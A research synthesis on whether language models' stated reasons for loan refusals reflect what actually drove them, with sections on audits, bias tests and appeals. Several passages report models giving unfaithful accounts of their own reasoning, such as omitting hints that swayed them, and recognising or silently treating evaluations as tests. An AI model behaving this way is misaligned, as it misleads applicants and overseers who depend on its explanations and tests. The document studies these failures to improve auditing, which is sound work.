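An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what drove the model's output. It can be plausible without being faithful. For example, unstable income is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, so readers will tend to believe that explanation even if unstable income had no effect on the model's output.

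The standard test is to change the supposed cause and check whether the output and the explanation change with it. Suppose the bank adds a line to the file stating that both jobs continue, and runs the file again:

| Does the answer change? | Did the original reason mention employment? | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The reason was faithful on this point |
| Yes | No | The reason left out something that mattered |
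| No | Yes | The reason was false, or something else was enough for a refusal |
| No | No | Nothing against the reason |

One such change can't tell a false reason from a true one that was not the only ground for refusal. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, therefore use two measures, the necessity and the sufficiency of each factor $f$:

$$PN(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\bigl[M(x_{-f}^{(t)})\neq y\bigr]\qquad PS(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\bigl[M(x_{+f}^{(t)})=y\bigr]$$

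Here $y$ is the model's original answer and $n$ is the number of runs. The input $x_{-f}$ differs from the original only in factor $f$, while $x_{+f}$ keeps $f$ and drops the other information that the test can change. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If changing the employment record turns two of three refusals into approvals, the record's necessity is 2/3. If the model still answers "decline" in all three runs when the employment record is kept and the other entries are blank, the record's sufficiency is 1.

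Some researchers doubt that such tests suit explanations that a language model writes about itself. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues, among other objections, that these models are too sensitive to small changes in input for comparisons between similar inputs to be reliable. This objection is a reason to include a control, like the irrelevant line in the payslip test described earlier, but it gives little reason to believe untested explanations.

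### Loans and financial advice

The evidence closest to the loan case comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, which tested seven language models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications in paired versions that differed in one attribute. The aim was to find attributes that shifted the decisions but seldom appeared among the stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one such pair, the model rejected the first application, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the second, which had the same ratio, on the stated grounds that the applicant's good credit outweighed it.

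Five of the seven models approved women slightly more often than men, by up to about three percentage points, usually without citing sex. Grok 4.1 Fast was one of the five, although personal attributes came up far more often in its reasoning than in the other models', sometimes with a remark that they were irrelevant to the loan.

These shifts are small, so the stated reasons may have been accurate for most applicants. The method looks for factors missing from the stated reasons, so it can't show how often the stated factors are the right ones. But it does show that an explanation mentioning only debts and income doesn't rule out discrimination.

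Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, tested how well the factors a model cites match those that influenced its choice. They gave eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models 100 invented client profiles with 18 entries each, such as age, financial goals and assets. Each model had to choose one of 13 financial advisors for the client and name the three entries that had influenced the choice most. The researchers then changed or isolated the entries and ran each altered profile three times.

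The order in which a model listed its three factors agreed only weakly with their measured influence. The average rank correlation was about 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In about 58% of responses, at least one uncited factor scored higher than the weakest cited factor.

Chance must account for some of the cases in the 58%, because the figure compares the highest of 15 uncited scores with the lowest of three cited ones, and each score rests on three runs. In a second task, where models rated the risk of a prompt, there was usually at most one uncited factor to compare, and the rate was 26% for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. The rate also fell with more reasoning. GPT-5.4 left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score than one it cited in 76% of its advisor choices without reasoning, and in 40% at the highest reasoning setting.

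Across all the clients, the entries that models cited most often also tended to matter most, with a correlation of 0.90 for necessity. A bank could therefore learn a fair amount about what its model generally responds to by reading thousands of stated reasons. But the reason in one person's letter, which is the one that person has to contest, is much less dependable.

### Evidence in favour of the model's own account

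Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for trusting these explanations. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and explain each answer. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar person, with and without the explanation.

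The researchers report the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain would be 10 of the possible 30 points, or 33%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. They also outperformed explanations that other models had written for the same answer by about two to four percentage points. This suggests that a model's own explanation contains some information that nobody can get from its answers alone, which is a reason not to have a different model write the refusal letter.

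However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the second person differed in education or occupation, but not when the difference was in sex, race or age. The researchers think this is mostly because models are poor at describing how they use the factors that matter for the task, and they see little sign that the explanations hide a social bias. This is not very reassuring for an applicant whose case depends on employment, since occupation is one of the factors for which explanations were more likely to mislead.

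The experiment also used short descriptions with clearly labelled facts. A model that misreads a payslip may fail in ways this design can't detect, because the predicting models receive the same clean facts.

### The reasoning that precedes an answer

The reasoning that many models write before they answer may not be more trustworthy than a reason written afterwards, even though the model can use it to arrive at the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the pattern. When the user instead suggested a wrong answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points.

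Chen, Benton and colleagues tested the same idea on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked exam questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews these experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a detailed account can still omit what influenced the answer.

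A loan file can also contain hints, such as a branch employee's note that the customer "seems risky". But these experiments planted hints in exam questions and looked only at cases where the model followed them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues object that newer models follow such hints less often, which makes these tests less informative. Using ordinary questions without planted hints, they found that the reasoning text, much like the explanations, was useful for prediction.

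The newest models may rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra is harder to use for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can compare two sets of payslips without writing anything down, its written reasoning may not show the comparison.

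When a model does write out its reasoning, the bank often sees only a summary. By late 2025, this was normal for the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The summary may leave out the line that shows the misreading, and the bank can't compare it with the original. Even the full text would be the model's account of its reasoning, not a record of how it reached the decision.

### Counterfactuals that the model writes

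Instead of running the many queries of a counterfactual search, a bank could ask the model what would have had to be different. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the answers are true. In one task, seven models judged from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers ran all 1,920 combinations of the two through each model, so they knew where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter each case so that it would give the opposite answer, and submitted the altered case in a new conversation.

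When no further instructions were given, 97% of the altered cases got the opposite answer, but most of the changes were much larger than necessary. When the same researchers asked about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often turned a cheaper house into the largest one the data allowed, a five-bedroom house of 10,000 square feet. A similar explanation for a refused loan would tell the applicant that the bank would have approved a millionaire, when a much smaller increase in wealth would have been enough.

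When the researchers asked the models for the smallest change that would reverse their answer, only 36% of the altered cases in the income task got the opposite answer. An applicant who followed such advice would usually be refused again. No model found the smallest possible change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

Larger models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to make small edits to film reviews and pairs of sentences that would change the models' own classifications. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling of model size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear relation between success and a model's general ability, though they required the smallest possible change and measured it exactly.

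Kalyvas and colleagues also found that when they first asked a model to identify the key evidence, its edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important. But these edits changed the model's classification less often. A bank that rewrote its prompt until the explanations sounded right could therefore make them less faithful.

Decisions made under written rules are easier to explain, but only if the explainer has the rules. Arunkumar V had language models explain refusals that a separate program had made. For refusals that had several reasons, the open model Gemma 4 31B named facts that could reverse the decision in 97% of cases when the prompt included the rules. Without the rules, the figure was 58% overall and 15% for public housing. Three smaller models were given the rules and asked exactly what the person should change, but following their advice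 precisely worked only about one time in five.

The bank can avoid much of this trouble by running the application through the model again with the suggested change before it sends the letter. This takes only a few queries and shows whether "continuous employment would have been enough" is true for this model and this file.

### Methods that disagree

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches calculate an explanation from the model's outputs instead of relying on the model's own account, but such methods can contradict each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data that included German credit records. The methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most in the same case. Data scientists told the researchers that they had no principled way to resolve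 such disagreements and often chose a method they knew or preferred.

The methods can give different results even when each is calculated correctly, because they measure different things and SHAP values also depend on the bank's choice of typical applicant. If the bank compares the applicant with people who have almost no debts, the applicant's debts will look like a major cause of the refusal. If it compares the applicant with people who owe about the same, the employment record will account for nearly all of the refusal.

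*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) explains what this means for disputes. An engineer repairing a model wants the most informative method, but a bank facing an appeal would rather have the explanation that is easiest to defend. It can often get one, because the bank picks the method and its settings. The applicant can't check the explanation against a correct one, because none exists. An expert with enough access to examine the explanation properly could also test the decision directly, and would hardly need the explanation. A model's owner can even make such explanations deliberately misleading.

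A supervisor could limit this freedom by prescribing the method and the comparison group before any dispute arises, or by requiring the bank to hand over every test it ran. That would prevent the bank from choosing a convenient result afterwards, although the prescribed method would still be one of several reasonable ones.

For language models, methods that test the outputs still seem better than the model's own explanations. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares the two on deciding whether two records describe the same thing, which resembles working out whether two payslips belong to the same job. The output-testing methods were substantially more reliable but cost much more to run. The models' own explanations were only weakly faithful, and sometimes less so when the model had matched the records wrongly. People who appeal with good reason have mostly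 received wrong decisions, so averages over all decisions may overstate how faithful the models' explanations are in their cases.

The same paper presents a sensible compromise, a tool called Ellmer that uses the model's explanation to choose what to test. Ellmer kept the quality of the separate methods with fewer queries. The bank could similarly treat "unstable income" as a reason to test the employment record first.

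### What access to the weights adds

As a language model works through a text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each step. Someone with the weights can record them, and in 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a way to turn them into readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

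1. One copy of the model receives a list of activations and writes a description in words.
2. Another copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
3. Training adjusts both copies so that the reconstruction becomes more accurate.

A description that leaves out something important should make the numbers harder to reconstruct. During training, the descriptions became more informative and included details the model could infer from the context, such as a user's gender or occupation. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. The researchers checked these findings with other techniques.

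In the loan example, the provider could apply the method at the point where the model reads the second employer's payslips. A description such as "applicant has changed jobs" would be a strong sign of the misreading. The method might also reveal that the model had inferred the applicant's sex, but that alone would not show that sex affected the decision, because a model can represent a fact without using it.

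The descriptions may also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. Reconstruction accuracy is only a substitute for a direct check, because a description could allow a good reconstruction and still contain a false detail.

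According to Lindsey's update of December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has found it difficult to explain their mechanisms completely and has moved towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that turn internal activity into text, and the company already bases some of its monitoring on them. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. If the developer won't rely on them alone to catch a misbehaving model, a court should be slow to accept them as proof of why a bank refused a loan.

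The bank can't use these tools on a hosted model. It would have to send the file to the provider, which would need the same model version and a reason to cooperate. A bank that runs an open model can use them more easily, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for several popular open models.

### What an appeal can use

An explanation can expose a misread fact even if it isn't faithful. If the model's output contains "first job ended in March" and the payslips show pay in April, the applicant can have the false statement corrected, whatever role it played in the refusal. For this reason alone, the bank should give applicants everything the model wrote about them, including the parts the bank doesn't trust.

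Explanations are also a good source of suspicions to test. Without the words "unstable income", the bank might never have thought of the employment record. The result of the payslip test holds even if the stated reason was invented.

None of these methods can prove the real reason for a refusal. A bank shouldn't write "we refused your application because of unstable income" when it knows only that the model produced those words. Its account is easier to defend if it states what the model returned, which changes to the application it tested and how often the answer changed. A bank also can't defend itself against a claim of discrimination by pointing out that the explanation never mentioned sex or religion.

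Nobody yet knows how often a stated reason is right in a realistic loan case, because most experiments use tables or short texts and few concentrate on wrong decisions. A better experiment would use several thousand files of scanned payslips and bank statements, and models in which the researchers had planted reasons for refusing. One model could mark down people with two employers, and another could treat overlapping jobs as successive ones. *Biases in the Blind Spot* did something similar on a small scale by writing 20 preferences into a model's instructions.

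For every refusal, the researchers would collect the stated reason, the reasoning summary, a tested counterfactual, a SHAP analysis and a description of the internal activity, and count how often each matched the known cause. They would report the results for wrong refusals separately. They would also need files that the models misread without interference, since planted faults may be easier to find. If the stated reasons matched the cause in 95 of 100 wrong refusals, a bank could reasonably put them in its letters with a short warning. If they matched in only 60, the bank should send the test results instead.

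## What can be found by testing a model without its weights?

An explanation of one refusal does not show whether the model marks down everyone with two jobs or everyone with a certain kind of name. Finding that out requires testing the model on many files, which a bank can do by sending queries. If queries reveal most of what matters, refused applicants need little from the model provider, but if they miss a lot, regulators and auditors have a stronger claim to the weights and the training data.

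### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out what auditors can do with different kinds of access. Applied to the loan model, their scheme looks roughly like this:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | The output for any input | How often the model approves certain files, and whether a change alters the answer |
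| Output probabilities (one form of grey-box) | How close the model came to a different answer | Effects too small to flip an answer, with fewer queries |
| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further | Whether behaviour that the provider trained away returns easily |
| Weights (white-box) | The model's numbers and internal activity | Whether the model infers an applicant's race or sex, and which inputs make it fail |
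| Training data and documents ("outside-the-box") | Data, code, internal test results | Whether the data contained certain records, and which faults the provider knew about |

An auditor with the weights but no documents still can't tell what was in the training data.

Casper and colleagues object that the results of black-box tests depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the test can also change the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how the actual system behaves and work the same way whatever is inside it. The paper also leaves room for stronger access in some cases, which narrows its disagreement with Casper and colleagues.

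### The paired test

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out identical résumés under different names and counting the replies. An auditor can test a language model the same way by submitting a file twice with one attribute changed. If the answers differ consistently, the changed attribute caused the difference.

The number of files this takes depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the model approves 70% of applicants with one employer and 65% of those with two. An auditor who compares two separate groups of applicants might want an 80% chance of detecting this gap (the test's power), and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. Each group then needs

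$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx\frac{7.85\times(0.21+0.2275)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}370$$

files. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the approval rates, and the statistical constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

The groups have to be this large because applicants also differ in income, debts and much else. In a paired test both versions share all of that, so only the pairs with two different answers matter. Suppose the model approves only the one-employer version in 7% of pairs ($b$) and only the two-employer version in 2% ($c$). The gap is still five points, but the auditor needs far fewer files:

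$$n_{\text{pairs}}\approx\frac{7.85\times[(b+c)-(b-c)^2]}{(b-c)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.09-0.0025)}{0.0025}\approx 275$$

That makes 550 runs instead of about 2,750. The saving shrinks if the model often changes its answer by chance. If the two answers in a pair were unrelated, the same formula would give about 1,370 pairs.

An appellant with a single file and no access to the bank's instructions can't run such a test. The bank has the instructions and thousands of old applications, and at 5 cents a run, the 550 runs would cost 27.50 euros. Much larger tests are also feasible. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of résumés for each model it compared.

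*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes how several outside auditors can each query a model and share only summary statistics. A consumer organisation might collect files from its members for such an audit, but the bank would have to let it query the loan tool itself, because the same model may behave differently under other instructions. The files would also have to resemble those of the bank's real applicants, or the audit could overstate or understate the gap.

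### A mortgage experiment from 2024

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, report an April 2024 experiment on models that are now several generations old. They took 1,000 real American mortgage applications and made six versions of each, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each of the 6,000 versions and at what interest rate.

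The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with otherwise identical files, about the same effect as lowering the credit score by 120 points. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap grew to 13.3 percentage points. All eight models in the study suggested higher rates for Black applicants, but not all approved them less often.

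Banks don't normally tell a model an applicant's race. When the researchers gave only a name that most people associate with one race, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10.

Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest gap by about 60%. A reminder to comply with fair lending laws helped less.

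Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, suspect that such instructions may mask bias without removing it. They also found racial gaps in loan decisions, using open models from mid-2024. Their remedy, which adjusts the model's internal activity, reduced the gaps by a third on average, but it requires the weights. An applicant may not care whether the bank removed a bias or only masked it, provided that it no longer affects decisions. The bank has more reason to care, because a masked bias could return when someone rewrites the instructions, so it should repeat the test after every change.

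### Audits of current models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about applications for jobs, loans and emergency treatment. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no reliable difference between demographic groups in any of the 36 comparisons they had planned.

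This doesn't show how much models have improved since 2024, because the files and instructions were different. The comparable result is the 1.3-point gap from names alone, not the 8.5-point gap. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 different loan files, each submitted under 40 different names, and caution against treating their result as a certificate of fairness.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), by Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, reached a similar result with Gemma 3, a small open model from Google. The researchers gave the model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, with one application in each pair under a name typical of Black Americans and the other under a name typical of white Americans. The model approved only the application with the white name in 12 pairs, and only the one with the Black name in 10. A fair coin tossed 22 times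 would give a split at least this uneven 83% of the time. Because so few answers changed with the name, the test would probably have detected a gap of one percentage point between the approval rates.

Smaller tests are much less informative. *MASCA* (2025) reports that changing the applicant's gender altered 14 of 115 outcomes in a credit assessment system that combines several language-model agents. With that many changes among so few files, a test can reliably detect only gender gaps of about nine percentage points or more.

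*Biases in the Blind Spot* also found only small shifts in loan approvals, some of which favoured women and religious minorities. Current models therefore don't seem to share one large bias in simple loan decisions, though a particular model may have a small bias in either direction.

#### Bias in reading the documents

The results are worse for an earlier step, reading the applicant's bank statements. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 47 questions that mortgage staff ask about such statements. Tidalwave, a company that employs some of the authors, helped fund the work. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 80.8%, on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists.

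The researchers also added a deposit from a named person and asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. On average, the models flagged it 15.7% of the time when the name was English and 74.0% when it was not. Asking what "could be" foreign encourages caution, but a name is weak evidence of where money came from. A bank would miss this difference if it tested only the final "approve" or "decline" on tidy summaries.

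#### The way people write

Tests that change only a claimant's name may miss bias in decisions about public benefits. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real conversations between people and chatbots before questions about eligibility for American government benefits. Each question already contained all the relevant facts, so the earlier conversation should have made no difference. Yet the answers of both models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, varied with the ethnicity and gender of the person who had written the conversation. Some of this variation may reflect what people talked about rather than how they wrote. Even so, deleting a claimant's name from a letter may not hide their ethnicity or gender from a model.

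#### Tests that the model recognises

The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested often recognised that they were being tested. When they had to rank identical files under different names, they declared a tie every time, and when asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also declared ties between files that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may just mean that the files were otherwise the same. Either way, such a comparison can't reveal a preference. When the researchers hid the comparison among files of varying quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. A bank should likewise mix its test files with ordinary ones.

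A test should also put the question to the model in the form used for real decisions. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) found that models deciding on charitable aid favoured ethnic minorities when rating applicants one at a time, but penalised some minorities when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or medicine, but they found that being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as belonging to any demographic group.

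### What queries miss

Rare failures are easy to miss. If the model badly misreads one file in 1,000, a test of 300 random files has a 74% chance of containing no such file. It takes about 3,000 files to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A tester who already suspects that overlapping payslips cause errors can prepare 50 such files and find the fault quickly, but this only works for faults the tester has thought of. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards an error, and so search for faults more efficiently.

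Many errors repeat, which makes them easier to study once someone has found them. Toles and colleagues asked each question about two different sets of documents with the same correct answer. When Gemini answered incorrectly using the first set, it also answered incorrectly using the second 76% of the time, compared with 7% when its first answer was correct.

Like the payslip test, queries show that a change matters but not why. Further tests can narrow down the cause, but they can't trace the fault to a part of the model.

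Queries also can't reveal a bias that doesn't currently affect the answers. Tripathy and Buckmann measured how Gemma's internal activity differed between the Black and white versions of their files, then added a multiple of that difference while the model processed 32 approved applications with white names. At high strength, this turned almost all the approvals into refusals. The reverse adjustment to refused applications with Black names had little effect. The model evidently carried information about race that could change its decisions, even though its ordinary answers were even-handed. But the researchers amplified the difference as much as 40 times, so the result doesn't show that race affected any real decision. The finding matters more to a supervisor assessing how safely a bank can alter the model than to someone who has already been refused.

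#### Training data about the applicant

Suppose the training data included an old court notice about a debt that the applicant has since paid. The bank could replace the applicant's name with an invented one and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the cause might be the notice or what the name suggests about the person's origins. If it doesn't, the notice may still be in the data. Only someone who can search the training data can settle whether the notice is there. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers who directly examined widely used public datasets found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked.

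#### What happened to the loans

Testing a model's answers also can't show whether the refusals were justified. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) used repayment records for about 80,000 real loans from an online lender and found that the errors in the model's risk estimates differed by borrowers' race and gender. The model was not a language model. The lender holds such records, so an auditor needs its cooperation, but doesn't need the weights.

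### Different lenders, same mistake

A refused applicant can try another bank, but this helps less if that bank's model makes the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies built them.

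Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked at random, only 0.3% ($0.75^{20}$) would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the figure overstates the harm.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports real outcomes from employers that screened applicants with models from one vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten.

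These figures concern jobs, and lenders may differ. But in the test of bank statements, models from four companies (Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot) flagged the deposit as possibly foreign every time the name was in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. Four banks using different suppliers could all flag deposits from an applicant's relatives for this reason, so a second refusal is weak evidence that the first was right.

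### Secure access to the weights

Providers worry that auditors with access to the weights could leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their analyses through a special interface while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Auditors could first develop their methods on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Or they could work in a secure room on the provider's premises, as nuclear inspectors do on site, under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest.

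The secure room is the more practical option today, since Anthropic and OpenAI already have similar arrangements with outside evaluators. The interface is harder to build because some results that seem harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and someone would have to rule on disputed requests.

A financial supervisor should run the cheap paired tests before asking for either kind of access, and should ask for the weights only if those tests leave a specific question unanswered.

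### Proving which model ran

The bank may also want proof that the provider ran the model it promised, and not a cheaper one. Cryptography can supply this without revealing the weights:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights that it can't later change unnoticed.
2. With each answer, it calculates a proof that these weights turned this input into this output.
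3. The bank, or a court, checks the proof.

The second step is very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds of proving time for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A model makes one pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

Proofs take less computation than they once did, but still too much. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a speed of about 57 tokens a minute on an ordinary processor for a model with only 0.27 billion parameters. At that speed, a proof for a 10,000-token loan file would take about three hours. Qwen3.5, one of the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, uses 17 billion parameters for each token. If the time rose in proportion, the same proof would take more than a week, though better hardware would shorten this.

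*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method that opens only a path through the network to inspection instead of proving the whole calculation. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it took milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. But each proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and includes a few of the weights. That may be acceptable to a provider whose customers want regular checks against model substitution.

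Even a perfect proof would add little for the refused applicant, because it would confirm only that a particular model received the payslips and returned "decline", which the bank doesn't deny. The proof would be equally valid if the model had misread the payslips. It would be valuable if the bank reran the file and got "approve", but the provider insisted that it had never changed the model.

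## Do appeals and human reviewers correct wrong decisions?

The applicant with two jobs may have payslips that prove the mistake, and the bank may have test results that confirm it. The refusal still stands until the applicant appeals and someone at the bank changes the decision. Many people never appeal, and reviewers often fail to correct wrong decisions.

### Appeals in American health insurance

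Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own Medicare insurance. For many treatments, the insurer must give its approval beforehand, which is known as prior authorization. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, gives these totals:

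| | Number in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of refusals |
| Reversed in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

Appeals therefore reversed 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9.3%, of all refusals. Another 3.6 million refusals stood because nobody appealed. The figures cover every refusal, whether or not the insurer used AI, so they measure how well appeals work rather than how often AI is wrong.

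Appeal rates vary widely between insurers. Patients and doctors appealed 19.9% of refusals at CVS Health and 1.6% at Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals. Kaiser reversed 51% of those appealed, or less than 1% of all its refusals. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals, which reversed less than 2% of all refusals.

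KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer figures for the largest insurers. In 2025 these insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in private plans under Medicaid (the public insurance for people with low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% may not be a decline from the earlier 80.7%, because it leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests.

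Outside review may partly explain the gap between the three programmes. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The other two programmes have no automatic outside review. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this difference makes Medicare Advantage insurers look more carefully at the first appeal. A bank's reviewers might also take more care if they knew that an outsider would read every appeal they rejected.

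### The refusals that nobody appeals

The people who appeal refusals in Medicare Advantage are not a random sample, so their success rate doesn't show that four in five of all refusals were wrong. A doctor who has the missing test result is more likely to appeal than one who expected the refusal, which tends to make appealed refusals look worse than the rest. But some patients with a strong case are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can, so errors among the other refusals stay hidden.

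A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was unreasonable. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every reversed refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right. If $e$ is the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong, appeals corrected this share of all wrong refusals:

$$c=\frac{0.115\times 0.807}{0.115\times 0.807+0.885\,e}$$

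| Unappealed refusals that were wrong ($e$) | Wrong refusals that appeals corrected ($c$) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 80.7%, the same as among appeals | 11.5% |

The same published figures could therefore come from an appeal system that finds most errors or from one that misses nearly nine in ten. An insurer or a bank could find out which it has by having people decide again on 400 randomly chosen refusals that were not appealed. This would give the error rate to within about five percentage points.

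### Why people don't appeal

In the survey of 1,480 residents mentioned earlier, which the Dutch data protection authority commissioned, 37% did not know of their right to human intervention. Even among people who rated their digital skills highly, 40% did not know of this right. By comparison, PPC Land reports that 89% of respondents knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data and 81% knew they could have it corrected or deleted. Only 15% of those invited completed the survey, and all belonged to a citizens' panel, so awareness in the general population may well be lower.

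In the same survey, 19% of respondents said an organisation had at some point made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain it. Some of them had been refused loans. Of the 19%, 44% had complained to the organisation, 5% had contacted the authority and 39% had not complained. Of those who had not complained, 31% didn't know they could and 27% didn't know where or how. Another 20% thought the matter was not serious enough, and 18% saw no point.

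The 44% is much higher than the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, but the two are hard to compare. People are more likely to remember decisions that made them angry enough to complain, and some of these decisions may not have involved a computer.

Many people would not suspect that a computer was involved. The survey described someone who had waited a long time for social housing and was never invited to a viewing, and only 36% of respondents thought an algorithm was a likely cause. The scenario came from the real case of a man named Jason, who asked to see his data and discovered that software had excluded him from viewings because of an error in calculating his income. His position was much like the loan applicant's, except that nobody had sent him a refusal he could appeal.

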